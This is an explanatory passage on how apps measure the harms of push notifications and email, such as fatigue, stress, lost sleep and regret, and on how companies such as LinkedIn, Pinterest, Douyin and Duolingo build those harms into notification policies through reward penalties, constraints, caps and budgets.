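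A falling open rate can be an early sign of fatigue, since it can appear before people turn notifications off. But the rate also falls when a company sends more low-value messages, and rises when the least interested people leave. Comparing each person's open rate with their own past rate avoids the second problem, as long as the company keeps people in the data after they leave.

How long a company waits before counting a notification as ignored also affects the measurement. Fahlman, Mejtoft and Cripps (2018), in *Evaluation of Push Notifications for Social Media Applications*, surveyed 85 people, about nine in ten of them aged 18 to 29. Asked what they generally did with a social media notification, 55% chose "open later on". A company that waits only an hour will wrongly record many of these people as having ignored the notification.

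Silent disregard, when people leave notifications on but stop looking at them, is even harder to detect. A run of unopened messages is weaker evidence of disregard if the person rarely opened them before. If someone opens 20% of messages, independently of one another, the chance that the next 14 all go unopened is about 4%. For someone who opens 5%, a run of 59 is about as unlikely. At two messages a day, the company would need a week of data for the first person and a month for the second. Detection takes even longer if the policy responds to unopened messages by sending fewer.

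Even then, a sender may have lost a person's attention because of a meeting or a muted phone rather than anything it sent. One participant in the Finnish study never saw Socially's notifications because he hadn't kept the app running in the background. Others may have muted their phones. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016), a third of the volunteers deliberately managed notifications through the phone's ringer settings.

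### Does silence make people feel better?

Logs contain little about distraction or stress, so researchers have studied these by changing people's notification settings and asking how they feel. Pielot and Rello had 30 volunteers, mainly office workers and students, turn off alerts on all their devices for 24 hours, then compared their answers with those from an ordinary day. The pair had planned a week-long study, but many people refused to go that long without notifications.

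In *Silence Your Phones* (2016), Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn asked 221 Canadian students to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. Half the students started with alerts off. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) tested the common advice to turn off push notifications in a randomised trial with 205 people. The intervention lasted a week, and the researchers both logged phone use and asked about it in daily diaries.

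The three studies disagree about whether silence reduces distraction. On a scale from 1 to 5, Pielot and Rello's volunteers rated "I felt distracted" an average of 1.9 on the quiet day and 2.6 on the ordinary day. They also felt more productive on the quiet day. Kushlev and colleagues found slightly lower inattention in the quiet week (2.27 compared with 2.38 on a four-point scale) and a similar difference in hyperactivity. They call these effects medium-sized, but the 0.11 gap in inattention is only about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much students' scores varied. Putting the phone out of sight may also have helped. The students' productivity and well-being didn't differ significantly between the two weeks.

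*Beyond the Buzz* found that turning off alerts had no effect on distraction or productivity, and people did not check their phones less often or spend less time on them. The one benefit was that checking felt less habitual. People in all three studies knew whether their alerts were on, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Many people probably expected to feel better, which makes the lack of improvement in *Beyond the Buzz* more striking.

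Turning notifications off also had drawbacks. Pielot and Rello's volunteers worried more about missing notifications, with an average score of 2.9 compared with 1.8 on a normal day, and felt less connected to their social group. Eight of the 30 reported missing something important or urgent. Average stress was the same on both days, perhaps because some people relaxed while others worried. *Beyond the Buzz* also found that fear of missing out increased.

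### Three deliveries a day

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether people could get some of the benefits of silencing notifications without missing everything. After a baseline week, they randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to four groups for two weeks. One group received notifications as usual and another received none. For the other two, an app delivered notifications in batches, either every hour or at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. Everyone could still open an app to check for messages.

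The group that had notifications delivered three times a day did best. On seven-point scales, its average stress was 2.42, compared with 2.81 for people who received notifications as usual, and its average productivity was 4.94, compared with 4.37. People in this group were also in a better mood and unlocked their phones less often. Hourly delivery made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who received no notifications were no less stressed than those who received them as usual, but were more anxious, at 3.17 compared with 2.68.

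Three deliveries a day was the best schedule, but people on it felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications than people who received them as usual. The trial found no effect on depression, enjoyment of work, connection to others or the feeling of having used the phone too much. The researchers tested more than two dozen measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the benefits may be due to chance. They also left out the 31% of participants who didn't complete enough of the surveys, though people in the treatment groups were as likely to finish as those in the control group.

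These experiments changed notifications from every app, including messages from friends, so they can't show what would happen if one app sent fewer recommendations. Pielot and Rello's volunteers considered messaging apps the most important source of notifications, and those who planned to turn some notifications off often intended to keep the ones from messaging apps. Much of the anxiety caused by silence may therefore come from missing other people's messages, and people wouldn't necessarily feel it if an app stopped telling them about trending videos.

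A single app's effect on stress would also be hard to measure. *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) recorded 794,525 notifications from 278 people, who received a median of 56 a day. At that median, an app that sends three a day accounts for about 5% of a person's notifications. Even if it stopped sending them, the change in the person's overall stress would probably be too small to detect without a very large survey.

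### Sleep, errors and regret

Researchers can measure some harms without relying on people's opinions, for example by counting the mistakes that distraction causes. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds disrupted people's concentration and increased errors in a task with several steps. Pielot and Rello cite another in which notifications hurt performance even when people didn't respond to them. Measures based on opens or visits wouldn't capture that harm.

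Notifications can also disturb sleep. One person in the news experiment turned them off because they were "waking me up at night". An app records when it sent a message, but usually not whether the phone made a sound or anyone woke up. Sleep trackers can provide some of this information. *Causal effects of social media use*, a study in which Belgian students restricted their social media use, tracked 67 people's sleep and phone use over six weeks. A similar design could compare nights with and without late notifications, although researchers would still need the phone's logs to connect a particular awakening with a particular message.

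A visit that the user regrets may look successful in the logs. Suppose someone opens a notification, scrolls for 40 minutes and wishes they hadn't. The log records an open and a long session, both of which the company may count as benefits. The only direct way to find out whether users regret a visit is to ask them, preferably soon afterwards.

### Whether behaviour reveals trust

Surveys have mostly measured attitudes related to trust rather than trust itself. In the news experiment, people rated notifications on how helpful, beneficial, informative, interesting and annoying they were. The researchers averaged the five ratings because the answers were closely related. The average is a stable score, but it can hide people who find the alerts both useful and very annoying, and who may be close to turning them off.

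Fahlman and colleagues found that frequent social media alerts had made people resent push notifications in general, and that people's reactions depended on what they thought the sender wanted. Their sample was small and mostly young. If the finding holds more widely, an app's open rate will partly reflect resentment caused by other apps' notifications.

Companies usually infer trust from behaviour instead, by counting how many people keep notifications on, open them and come back. These measures sometimes contradict what people report. In the Finnish study, six of the 11 participants said they read Facebook more with Socially, so a company that measured only reading would have counted the notifications as a success. But the notifications also reduced interest in Facebook, and people found it more meaningful when they opened it themselves.

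Fitz and colleagues compared people's reports with their logged behaviour. People who received their notifications in three deliveries a day felt less interrupted and unlocked their phones less often. Those who received no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they did not unlock their phones significantly less often than usual. Some may have been checking for messages they feared they had missed. Kushlev and colleagues add that response speed can't show whether a message interrupted someone, because looking at the phone during a class is different from looking at it on a bus.

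Regret may be just as hard to infer from behaviour. Peña-Albert et al. (2026) studied a tool that helps people limit their phone use. People who accepted the tool's interventions behaved differently in the app from those who didn't, but reported regret about scrolling was not significantly associated with acceptance. Someone can regret their scrolling and still decline help, so a company shouldn't treat low use of such tools as evidence that users feel little regret.

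Surveys also have errors. Fitz and colleagues found that people greatly underestimated how many notifications they received, and wanted about half as many as they thought they got. Several weeks after the trial, participants didn't report noticing the benefits that their daily answers had shown. Counts from logs and same-day answers about feelings are therefore better than what people remember later.

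What people say they will do is some guide to what they later do. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2017) reports that about two-thirds of participants intended to change how they managed notifications after a day without them. Two years later, half of the participants were still following through. A company could test its own measures by asking a random sample of users whether a message was worth the interruption, then checking whether those who gave low scores were more likely to disable notifications months later.

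### People hidden by the average

A harm measure can improve on average while getting worse for the people who receive the most messages. Suppose these people make up 5% of an app's users, and a new policy raises the share of them who disable notifications each month from 4% to 5%, while lowering everyone else's from 1% to 0.9%. The overall rate falls from 1.15% to about 1.11%, even though the most heavily messaged users are now 25% more likely to disable notifications. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends separate estimates for groups such as new users, very active users and people who already receive many notifications. Douyin's count of people who get more than 30 pushes a day is another way to monitor the heaviest recipients.

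Counting refusals may miss people who are annoyed by notifications but never change their settings. Pielot and Rello cite a study in which only about 10% of people used settings as detailed as per-app controls. The default also affects who counts as having agreed. CNN and E! News asked people to allow notifications, while BuzzFeed News enrolled them automatically, so the share of users with notifications on did not measure the same thing across these apps.

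Changing notification settings can take many taps. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Available but Not Usable*, counted the taps needed to configure every notification setting inside four apps, using accounts registered to teenagers. The count was 83 on Instagram, 40 on TikTok, 27 on Snapchat and 16 on YouTube. Many categories were on by default, so a person who wanted fewer notifications had to turn off one category after another. The researchers didn't count taps in the phone's own notification controls, which may be a quicker way to silence an app entirely. Someone who dislikes one type of message may therefore put up with it or turn everything off.

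The researchers also watched 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 use the settings. One opened Instagram's notification page and left everything unchanged, explaining, "I usually don't touch it." Another used a temporary pause during school, which a count of permanent disablements would miss. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but it does show why a company shouldn't be reassured when few minors refuse notifications. Teaching may not change these habits quickly. A school programme described in *Digital media balance and mental health* had no significant effect on pupils' notification settings, though it did lead them to keep their phones further away while studying.

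People also differ in how they respond when notifications are silenced. *Phone Use While Programming* cites research showing that people with a strong fear of missing out, or a strong need to belong, think about their phones more when Do Not Disturb is on. In *Beyond the Buzz*, by contrast, turning off notifications did not reduce phone use, regardless of how prone people were to that fear. A company therefore can't assume that sending fewer notifications will always help anxious users, especially if the missing messages come from friends.

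The table lists a practical measure for each harm. The delays are approximate because few of these studies followed people for more than a few weeks.

| Harm | Measure | Typical delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of all notifications | Disablements per user | Days to months | People who pause, mute or ignore messages |
| Rejection of email | Unsubscribes and spam complaints per user | Days to months | People who delete email unread |
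| Dislike of one type of message | Unfollows, both per message and per user | Days to weeks | People who can't find the setting or don't use it |
| Abandoning the app | Uninstalls per user | Days to months | Whether notifications were the reason |
| Annoyance at one message | Dismissals per message | Seconds to hours | People who read the message and needed nothing more |
| Fatigue | Each person's open rate compared with their past rate | Weeks | Changes in the mix of messages |
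| Silent disregard | Unusually long runs of unopened messages | A week to several months | Busy periods, muted phones and failed delivery |
| Distraction | Errors in a task, or same-day surveys | Seconds to a day | Which app was responsible in daily life |
| Stress and anxiety | Repeated surveys in a randomised trial | Days to weeks | The small effect of any one app |
| Lost sleep | Sleep tracking matched with phone logs | One night | Whether a message caused the awakening |
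| Regret | A question soon after the visit | Minutes to hours | People who don't answer |
| Distrust | A question about whether messages are worth the interruption | Weeks to months | People who have already left |
| Missing something important | A question about what the person missed | Hours to days | Messages the person never learned about |

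## Putting the harm into the reward

Measuring harm changes a policy's behavior only if the harm affects the reward. A policy rewarded only for opens needs a horizon of months to learn that it loses opens when users disable notifications. Designers can instead subtract a penalty from the reward as soon as harm occurs. They can fix the penalty in advance, set a limit on harm and let an algorithm find the penalty that keeps harm within that limit, or train the policy for many possible penalties and choose one later.

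### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a weighted penalty for each disablement, each message or both:

$$r_t = v_t - \lambda\, x_t - c\, m_t$$

Here v is the number of visits before the next decision, x is 1 if the user disables notifications, and m is 1 if the app sends a message. The weight λ is the number of visits that one disablement counts for, and c is the penalty for each message, also in visits. Suppose a message adds p visits and raises the probability of disablement by d. A policy that maximizes only the immediate reward should send it only if p > c + λd. This is the break-even rule, except that a chosen number, λ, replaces the future opens the app would lose, and every message carries a penalty.

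The choice of λ can decide which policy a company prefers. In an invented example, a company tries three policies in its app, each on 10,000 users for a month. It estimates that someone who disables notifications will make 0.3 fewer visits a day from then on. λ is 9 if the company counts those lost visits for 30 days, 27 for 90 days, and about 110 for a year.

| Policy | Visits | Disablements | Score, λ = 9 | Score, λ = 27 | Score, λ = 110 |
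|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50,000 | 20 | 49,820 | 49,460 | 47,800 |
| Medium | 52,000 | 40 | 51,640 | 50,920 | 47,600 |
| Busy | 53,000 | 80 | 52,280 | 50,840 | 44,200 |
| Best to worst | | | Busy, Medium, Quiet | Medium, Busy, Quiet | Quiet, Medium, Busy |

Busy produces 1,000 more visits than Medium but 40 more disablements, or 25 extra visits per extra disablement, so Medium scores higher than Busy once λ exceeds 25. Medium produces 100 extra visits per extra disablement compared with Quiet, so Quiet scores higher than Medium once λ exceeds 100. Each policy ranks first under one of the three weights, although the assumed user behaviour is the same for all three weights.

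A fixed penalty suits a company that has a reasonable estimate of how much it loses when a user disables notifications. It doesn't cap the number of users who do so, though. If a better ranking model makes each message bring in more visits, the same λ will allow more users to disable notifications.

### A limit in place of a price

A company may find it easier to decide how much harm it will accept than what each case is worth. It can then set a constraint:

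$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{visits}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{disablements}] \le C$$

With a limit of 50 disablements, the app in the example would choose Medium, and with a limit of 30 it would choose Quiet. A learning algorithm usually handles the constraint by turning it back into a penalty and adjusting the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D - C)\big)$$

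D is the number of disablements under the current policy, and η sets the size of each adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises while harm is over budget and can fall once harm is safely below it.

For a limit on volume, the price has a simple form. Yuan and colleagues combine their model of how long LinkedIn users take to visit with a click model. They maximise the total uplift u of the messages sent, with a minimum number of expected clicks and a maximum number of messages. The solution is to send message i when

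$$u_i + a\,q_i > b$$

where q is the predicted chance of a click, a is the price attached to the click requirement and b is the price of a message. Suppose the click requirement is easily met, so a = 0, and five candidates have uplifts of 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the limit is two messages, any b from 0.03 up to just under 0.05 selects the right two.

Volume limits suit this method because an app can count messages as it sends them. Users may disable notifications weeks after the messages that provoked them, so a penalty based on disablements can keep rising after the policy has become careful enough, then fall too far once the delayed improvement appears in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that these methods can oscillate in general, and describes versions that reduce the swings by also responding to how far the limit is currently exceeded and how fast that excess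 is changing.

Sometimes no value of the weight λ selects the best policy within the limit. Suppose the app has a fourth policy with 50,500 visits and 30 disablements, and the limit is 35 disablements. The fourth policy is the best single choice within the limit, but it beats Quiet only if λ is below 50 and Medium only if λ is above 150, so it never ranks first. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes a system for countering abuse on a social network, notes that the penalised and constrained problems are not equivalent in general. That system periodically readjusts its multipliers to keep the two solutions close. The notification app could do better by giving Medium to three-quarters of users and Quiet to the rest, with an expected 35 disablements and 51,500 visits.

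Someone also has to choose the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) kept its multiplier fixed because the level of the constraint was hard to specify in practice. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) reports that traditional constrained methods worked poorly on a video platform that wanted more watch time without losing likes, follows and shares. Its alternative trains a separate policy for each of those responses, then trains a main policy to increase watch time while staying close to the others. This worked better in live tests, and the platform adopted it. The method would be awkward for disablement, however, because a policy trained only to avoid disablements would send nothing, and staying close to it would amount to penalizing every message.

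### Choosing the balance at run time

A company whose priorities change often may not want to retrain the policy each time. At Douyin, Zhang and colleagues define the return as

$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T}\big(r_j^+ - \lambda\, r_j^-\big)$$

where r⁺ is the benefit, such as user activity, and r⁻ is the harm, such as disablement. During training they draw λ at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the policy as an input. The policy learns how to act under many values of λ, and engineers can change the setting later without retraining.

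LinkedIn's newer system keeps the rewards separate even during training. Ocejo and colleagues train a Decision Transformer, a model that chooses actions to match a requested return, and set a target for each reward. In live tests, raising the target for clicks raised the click rate. A company can also set different targets for different groups of users.

Such a setting is useful only if the policy responds to it. When Zhang and colleagues added the target return to the many other inputs, it had little effect, and the model planned similar waits whether the target was low or high. After they changed the model so that the target multiplied the other inputs, the average wait at the lowest target settled at about 1.8 times the average wait at the highest.

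The range of settings also limits how much the harm can count. Douyin's benefit is 1 when a user becomes active during the day. If disabling notifications also counts as a harm of 1, even the highest setting treats the permanent loss of the channel as no worse than one missed day of activity. In the worked example, a λ of 1 would favour Busy by a wide margin. Engineers can correct this by scaling up the harm before training.

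### LinkedIn's three rewards

The system in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses fixed weights. At each decision k, the reward is

$$r_k = w_s\, s_k + w_c\, \hat{q}_k\, a_k - w_v\, a_k$$

where a is 1 if the system sends the notification and 0 if it doesn't, s is the number of visits before the next decision, and q̂ is the predicted chance of a click. The last term charges the policy for each notification. Prabhakar and colleagues use predicted clicks because an actual click is either 0 or 1, which makes a single observation noisy. A prediction of 0.04 gives the learner the estimated average straight away, but any error in the click model carries over into the policy.

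The policy learns by Q-learning, which uses the Bellman equation to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. For each logged decision, training moves the estimate towards

$$Y_k = r_k + \gamma^{\,t_{k+1}-t_k} \max_a Q(s_{k+1}, a)$$

The exponent is the time until the next decision, because notifications arrive at irregular intervals. Taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. A system learning online would try those actions and correct the estimates, but an offline system can't. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate its value.

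Conservative Q-learning adds a further correction. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data by minimising

$$\alpha\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{log}})\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a_{\text{log}}) - Y\big)^2$$

where a_log is the action in the log and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the current estimates are 3 for sending and 1 for waiting. If the log shows that the old policy waited, the bracket equals about 2.13. If it shows that the old policy sent, the bracket is only about 0.13. Where the old policy nearly always waited, training therefore pushes down the high estimate for sending, unless the few logged sends earned enough to support it.

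To choose the weights, LinkedIn's engineers started from earlier experiments and from analyses of how each measure related to long-term goals. They then trained many policies with different weights in parallel, compared them on logged data and tested the most promising ones on live users. In one comparison, they trained ten policies with each of four weights on predicted visits, because results varied between training runs. Policies trained with higher weights sent more notifications and gained more predicted visits.

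The offline estimates were better for ranking policies than for predicting the size of a gain. Across six policies tested both offline and live, the squared correlation between the two sets of results was 0.94 for volume, 0.90 for visits, 0.82 for click rate and 0.68 for weekly users. However, the offline figures were consistently too high. Offline, most policies trained with the conservative correction appeared to raise the main measures by more than 10% while sending 5% to 25% more notifications.

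The live gains were much smaller. The engineers tested double Q-learning, with and without the correction, against LinkedIn's best existing system, which sent a notification when a weighted sum of predicted visits and clicks exceeded a tuned threshold.

| Measure | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
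| Notifications | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

The changes in visits and weekly users look small partly because the totals include people who came without a notification. In a further test, training on predicted visits instead of observed ones raised visits by another 0.35% and cut notifications by 1.44%.

Both policies in the table learned from the same reward formula, with the same penalty for each notification, yet one sent more than the old system and the other sent less. Inflated estimates of the value of sending are a likely explanation. If so, a penalty of the right size can still fail to prevent over-sending when a policy's estimates of each message's value are too high.

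Prabhakar and colleagues name turning notifications off as a possible response to them and a common limit on them, yet include it in neither the reward nor the reported results. The reward penalizes the volume of notifications instead. Fewer notifications and a higher click rate are good signs, but they don't show that fewer people turned notifications off.

### Repetition

A penalty for each message is the same whether the message is new or nearly identical to yesterday's. Repetition needs a separate penalty, because an app that sends few messages can still bore people by sending the same thing.

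The language-learning app Duolingo has a pool of pre-written practice reminders and used to pick from it at random. In 2020, Yancey and Settles published a replacement that used a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns which ones earn the most reward. The reward was a completed lesson. They began with data from about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Many learners would have completed a lesson whatever the reminder, so Yancey and Settles compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

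An ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. But Duolingo's data showed that a reminder worked better when the learner hadn't seen it recently. The new algorithm, called a recovering bandit, marks down a recently used reminder and lets its score recover over time, following the forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. A rule of this kind is

$$\text{score} = s - g \cdot 2^{-n/h}$$

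where s is the reminder's score when fresh, n is the number of days since the learner last saw it, g is the full markdown and h is the number of days it takes to halve. With invented values of s = 0.06, g = 0.02 and h = 10, the score falls to 0.04 just after use and returns to 0.05 ten days later. Until then, a fresh reminder that scores 0.05 would beat it.

*Duo, the Push, and the Bandits* (Boykis, 2022) reports that the recovering bandit raised daily users by 0.5% and retention of new users by more than 2%. But the bandit chooses which reminder to send, not whether to send one, so lowering a reminder's score changes the wording people receive but not how often they are interrupted.

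Instagram's diversity framework can also reduce volume. For each candidate c, Meta multiplies the usual relevance score R by a penalty factor D:

$$\text{Score}(c) = R(c) \times D(c), \qquad D(c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(1 - w_i\, p_i(c)\big)$$

The dimensions i include the author, the content, the type of notification and the part of Instagram it comes from. In the basic version, p is 1 if the candidate is similar enough to any recent notification on that dimension, and 0 otherwise. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the markdown. Engineers can adjust each weight separately.

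Suppose a notification about a friend scores 0.10, the friend appeared in a recent notification, and the weight for authors is 0.5. The score falls to 0.05, so a candidate scoring 0.08 would move ahead of it. The top candidate must still meet a minimum standard, and if it doesn't, the system sends nothing. A very relevant repeat can still get through, because the reduction is proportional to its score. Meta gives no figures for the resulting fall in notifications or rise in click rate, and doesn't report the effect on how often users disable notifications.

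The basic version bases the penalty on the closest match among recent notifications, so a fifth notification about the same friend gets no larger penalty than a second. Meta plans to make the penalty grow with the number of notifications and with how closely they are spaced. However, penalizing the first repeat could be too early for some messages, at least if the aim is to get a response. *Learning by Repetition* (Agrawal and Tulabandula, 2020) models a "wear-in" period, in which repeated exposure makes people more likely to respond, followed by a "wear-out" period.

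### How penalties fail

In the worked example, λ measured the visits the company would lose if someone disabled notifications. The user's loss may be quite different. Someone woken at night by notifications loses sleep, and turning them off ends the problem. A penalty applied only when someone disables notifications therefore lowers the reward when the nuisance stops, but not during the weeks before.

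Making the weight more accurate for the company can make this worse. If disabling notifications would lead someone to make 0.02 fewer visits a day, instead of 0.3 fewer, their weight over a year is about 7 instead of 110. For the same expected gain, a policy with personal weights would accept about 15 times the risk of that person disabling notifications. The reward for engagement has a similar fault because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a user can open a notification without getting any value from it.

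Disablements are also rare, so they give the learner a weak signal. If the risk is 0.01% per message and λ is 110, the average penalty is 0.011 visits per message. In the log, however, about one message in 10,000 has a penalty of 110 and the rest have none. Estimating the average to within about 10% takes roughly a million messages, and the policy needs a separate estimate for each kind of user and situation. A larger λ doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise by the same amount as the signal. Designers can replace observed disablements with a predicted risk, as LinkedIn did with clicks, but the prediction has to be learned from the same rare events. A penalty on the number of messages sent avoids the noise, but it treats welcome and unwelcome messages alike.

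A policy can also reduce the penalised signal without reducing annoyance. Suppose two groups find an app's messages equally irritating. The first has a 0.1% risk of disabling notifications after each message, while the second rarely changes its settings and has a risk of 0.001%. With λ at 110, the expected penalty per message is 0.11 visits for the first group and 0.0011 for the second. If a message adds 0.02 visits, the policy will stop messaging the first group and keep messaging the second. Disablements will fall sharply, but the second group will be as irritated as before.

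A disablement penalty could miss someone like Boykis. She calls Duolingo's reminders repetitive and passive-aggressive, and says one of them makes her feel guilty every time. Yet they are among the few push notifications she keeps on, because she wants to learn Italian and thinks the nagging helps. In a log, she looks the same as someone who feels the same guilt but gets no benefit.

Penalties on repetition have a similar weakness. Meta hopes to use large language models to detect when two notifications mean the same thing, which would catch repeats that differ only in wording. But Meta also wants the models to vary the wording of notifications, which could help repeats get past any check that still relies on wording.

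## Caps, quiet hours and legal limits

A penalty lowers a policy's reward for over-sending, but it can't block a message. Companies therefore also set fixed limits, which separate software applies after the policy has chosen to send. A *cap* is the largest number of messages a person can get in a day or a week. A *minimum gap* is the shortest time allowed between messages, and *quiet hours* are times when the app sends only urgent messages. Apps can also ask for separate consent before sending advertising, and let users control the type and number of messages.

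### Why a penalty is not enough

A penalty or constraint in the reward usually applies to an average. A policy limited to an average of three messages per person per day could still send one message to 90% of users and 21 to the other 10%. A daily cap of five prevents this because it applies to each person separately.

*Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024) describes a weekly limit on the total number of people who unsubscribe from LinkedIn's marketing emails, which protects the company's mailing list, and another on the number of emails each member receives, which protects the member.

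A penalty also works only as well as the policy estimates the value of sending. One of LinkedIn's learned policies sent more than the old system despite a penalty on every message, probably because it overestimated that value. A cap doesn't depend on those estimates, and Douyin keeps a minimum gap as a similar safeguard around its learned policy.

Quiet hours help keep messages from waking people. The app's logs don't show that a message woke someone at 3 a.m., so a policy trained on those logs can't learn to avoid this harm unless the person reacts in the app. If the app holds six messages overnight and releases them all at 7 a.m., the person still gets a burst. The minimum gap between messages therefore has to apply to held messages too, and the app should drop any that are no longer useful.

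When several teams share a channel, the limits become part of a joint plan. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, writes the problem as a choice of which message j to send to which person i at which time τ:

$$\max \sum_{i,j,\tau} r_{ij\tau}\, z_{ij\tau} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,\tau} z_{ij\tau} \le f_i \ \text{ for every person } i$$

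Here z is 1 if the app sends the message and 0 if it doesn't, r is the message's predicted value, and f is the person's cap. The full version adds a cap for each channel, a total budget, and a minimum and maximum number of sends for each campaign. The minimums can conflict with the caps. If the campaign minimums add up to a million sends this week and the personal caps allow only 800,000, no plan satisfies both, and someone has to decide which limit to relax. If the company relaxes the caps, they stop protecting people in the weeks when most teams want to send.

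### LinkedIn's email diet

LinkedIn had a reputation for sending too much email, and a lawsuit by users in the United States cost it millions of dollars. In 2015 it roughly halved the amount of email it sent, and complaints fell by 65%, according to Digital Trends' *LinkedIn says it has a new plan for cutting email output*. If the two figures cover the same period and kinds of email, complaints per email fell by about 30%, so the emails that LinkedIn stopped sending had been more annoying than the rest. Both figures are LinkedIn's own totals, not the results of a controlled test.

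Later that year LinkedIn announced Air Traffic Controller, a system that would set daily and monthly limits on emails and hold back those about things a member had probably already seen on the site (The Next Web, *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email*, 2015).

*Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) weighs the benefits of each email against its costs, which include a worse opinion of the company and less attention to later messages. A patent application filed in the same year shows how such a system can work. Gupta and Liang (2017), in *Active User Message Diet*, reverse the usual problem. Instead of maximising activity within a limit on messages, their system looks for the smallest number of messages that still meets a target for activity:

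$$\min \sum_i n_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i \ge A, \qquad \sum_i K_i \le C$$

For each member i, n is the number of messages, P is the predicted chance that the member will be active after receiving them, and K is the expected number of complaints. A complaint is an unsubscribe or a spam report. LinkedIn chooses the activity target A and the complaint limit C.

This version removes one cause of over-sending because it stops once it has reached the target, whereas a policy that maximises activity will send any message with even a slightly positive effect. But the company can still raise the target every quarter, and the number of messages will rise with it. The sums also run over all members, so the complaints can still come from a few people. *Large scale multi-objective optimization*, a 2016 account of LinkedIn's methods, recommends a further limit, a strict cap on emails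 to any one user.

### Pinterest's weekly budget

Pinterest first limited its emails with minimum gaps rather than caps. From early 2016 it gave each type of email a "cooldown", the number of days before the same person could receive that type again. A model predicted how likely each person was to click on each type, and the system set a shorter cooldown for people whose predictions ranked high among all users. Every day it sent the best email that wasn't cooling down.

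The cooldowns limited how often the system could send each type of email, but not how many emails it sent in total. Each new type that engineers added gave the system something to send on days when the others were all cooling down. The cooldowns were also hard to tune. Zhao, who led the later work, says the team had no clear way to decide whether one should last 12 days or 14.

The replacement gives each person a weekly budget of messages. A program called a pacer loads the budget at the start of the week and spreads it over the days, so a budget of three might allow messages on Monday, Thursday and Sunday. A ranking model picks the best message available on those days, and the person gets nothing on the others.

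To set the budget, Pinterest needed to know how volume affects unsubscribing. Its ordinary logs were misleading because they counted only the messages sent. If someone due to get seven messages a week unsubscribed after two, the logs showed two, which made it seem that low volume caused unsubscribing. Yan explains that Pinterest therefore assigned weekly maximums at random and trained its model on the assigned number instead of the number sent.

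A second model predicted how active people would be after unsubscribing. It used their activity in the fifth week, because activity took about four weeks to settle. A third predicted activity at each volume. Together they give the value of a weekly budget k:

$$U(k) = s(k)\,L + \big(1 - s(k)\big)\,A(k)$$

where s is the chance of unsubscribing, L is the person's activity after unsubscribing, and A is their activity if they stay subscribed. In this invented example, the person would be active on 1.2 days a week after unsubscribing.

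| Weekly budget | Active days if subscribed | Chance of unsubscribing | Expected active days | Change per added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.5% | 1.996 | |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1% | 2.091 | +0.095 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 3% | 2.151 | +0.030 |
| 7 | 2.20 | 8% | 2.120 | −0.010 |

A system that considered only subscribers would choose seven messages, but four is best when it also accounts for the people who leave. Pinterest also stops adding messages when the next one is worth less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 active days, this person would get two messages.

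Yan reports that the system cut volume by 6% to 24% and raised click rates by 11% to 31% and measures of site engagement by 1% to 3%. Very active users got fewer emails, with no significant fall in their activity. People active on only one to three of the past 28 days got more emails and visited more. New users got fewer messages in their first days, when Pinterest knew too little about them to make good recommendations.

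Zhao says the rise of about 2% in daily users equals about a tenth of the daily users whom notifications bring in. Notifications would then account for roughly a fifth of Pinterest's daily users, which helps explain why a company might hesitate to set a low cap by hand.

The budget protects users only to the extent that their interests are included in the formula. If someone would be just as active after unsubscribing, L equals A and the formula has no penalty for making them unsubscribe. A fixed maximum above the personal budgets would still limit how many messages that person receives.

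### Spreading a budget over the day

A daily budget still leaves open when to use it. Kuaishou gives each user a daily quota, and *TIM* (2024) describes how the app divides it among time slots. If p is the predicted click rate in each slot, n is the number of notifications and q is the quota, the app solves

$$\max \sum_i p_i\, n_i - \beta \sum_i n_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = q,\; n_i \ge 0$$

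The squared term penalises sending many notifications in the same part of the day. Suppose the quota is three and the click rates in the morning, afternoon and evening are 2%, 4% and 6%. With β = 0, all three notifications go out in the evening. With β = 0.01, the best plan is none in the morning, one in the afternoon and two in the evening. With β = 0.02, the best plan averages 0.5 in the morning, 1 in the afternoon and 1.5 in the evening.

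The quota is an equality constraint, so it acts as a target rather than a cap, and the app plans to use all of it even on a day when no slot looks good. Changing the equals sign to "at most" would let the app send fewer messages, provided the objective also penalized each one.

### The case against a fixed cap

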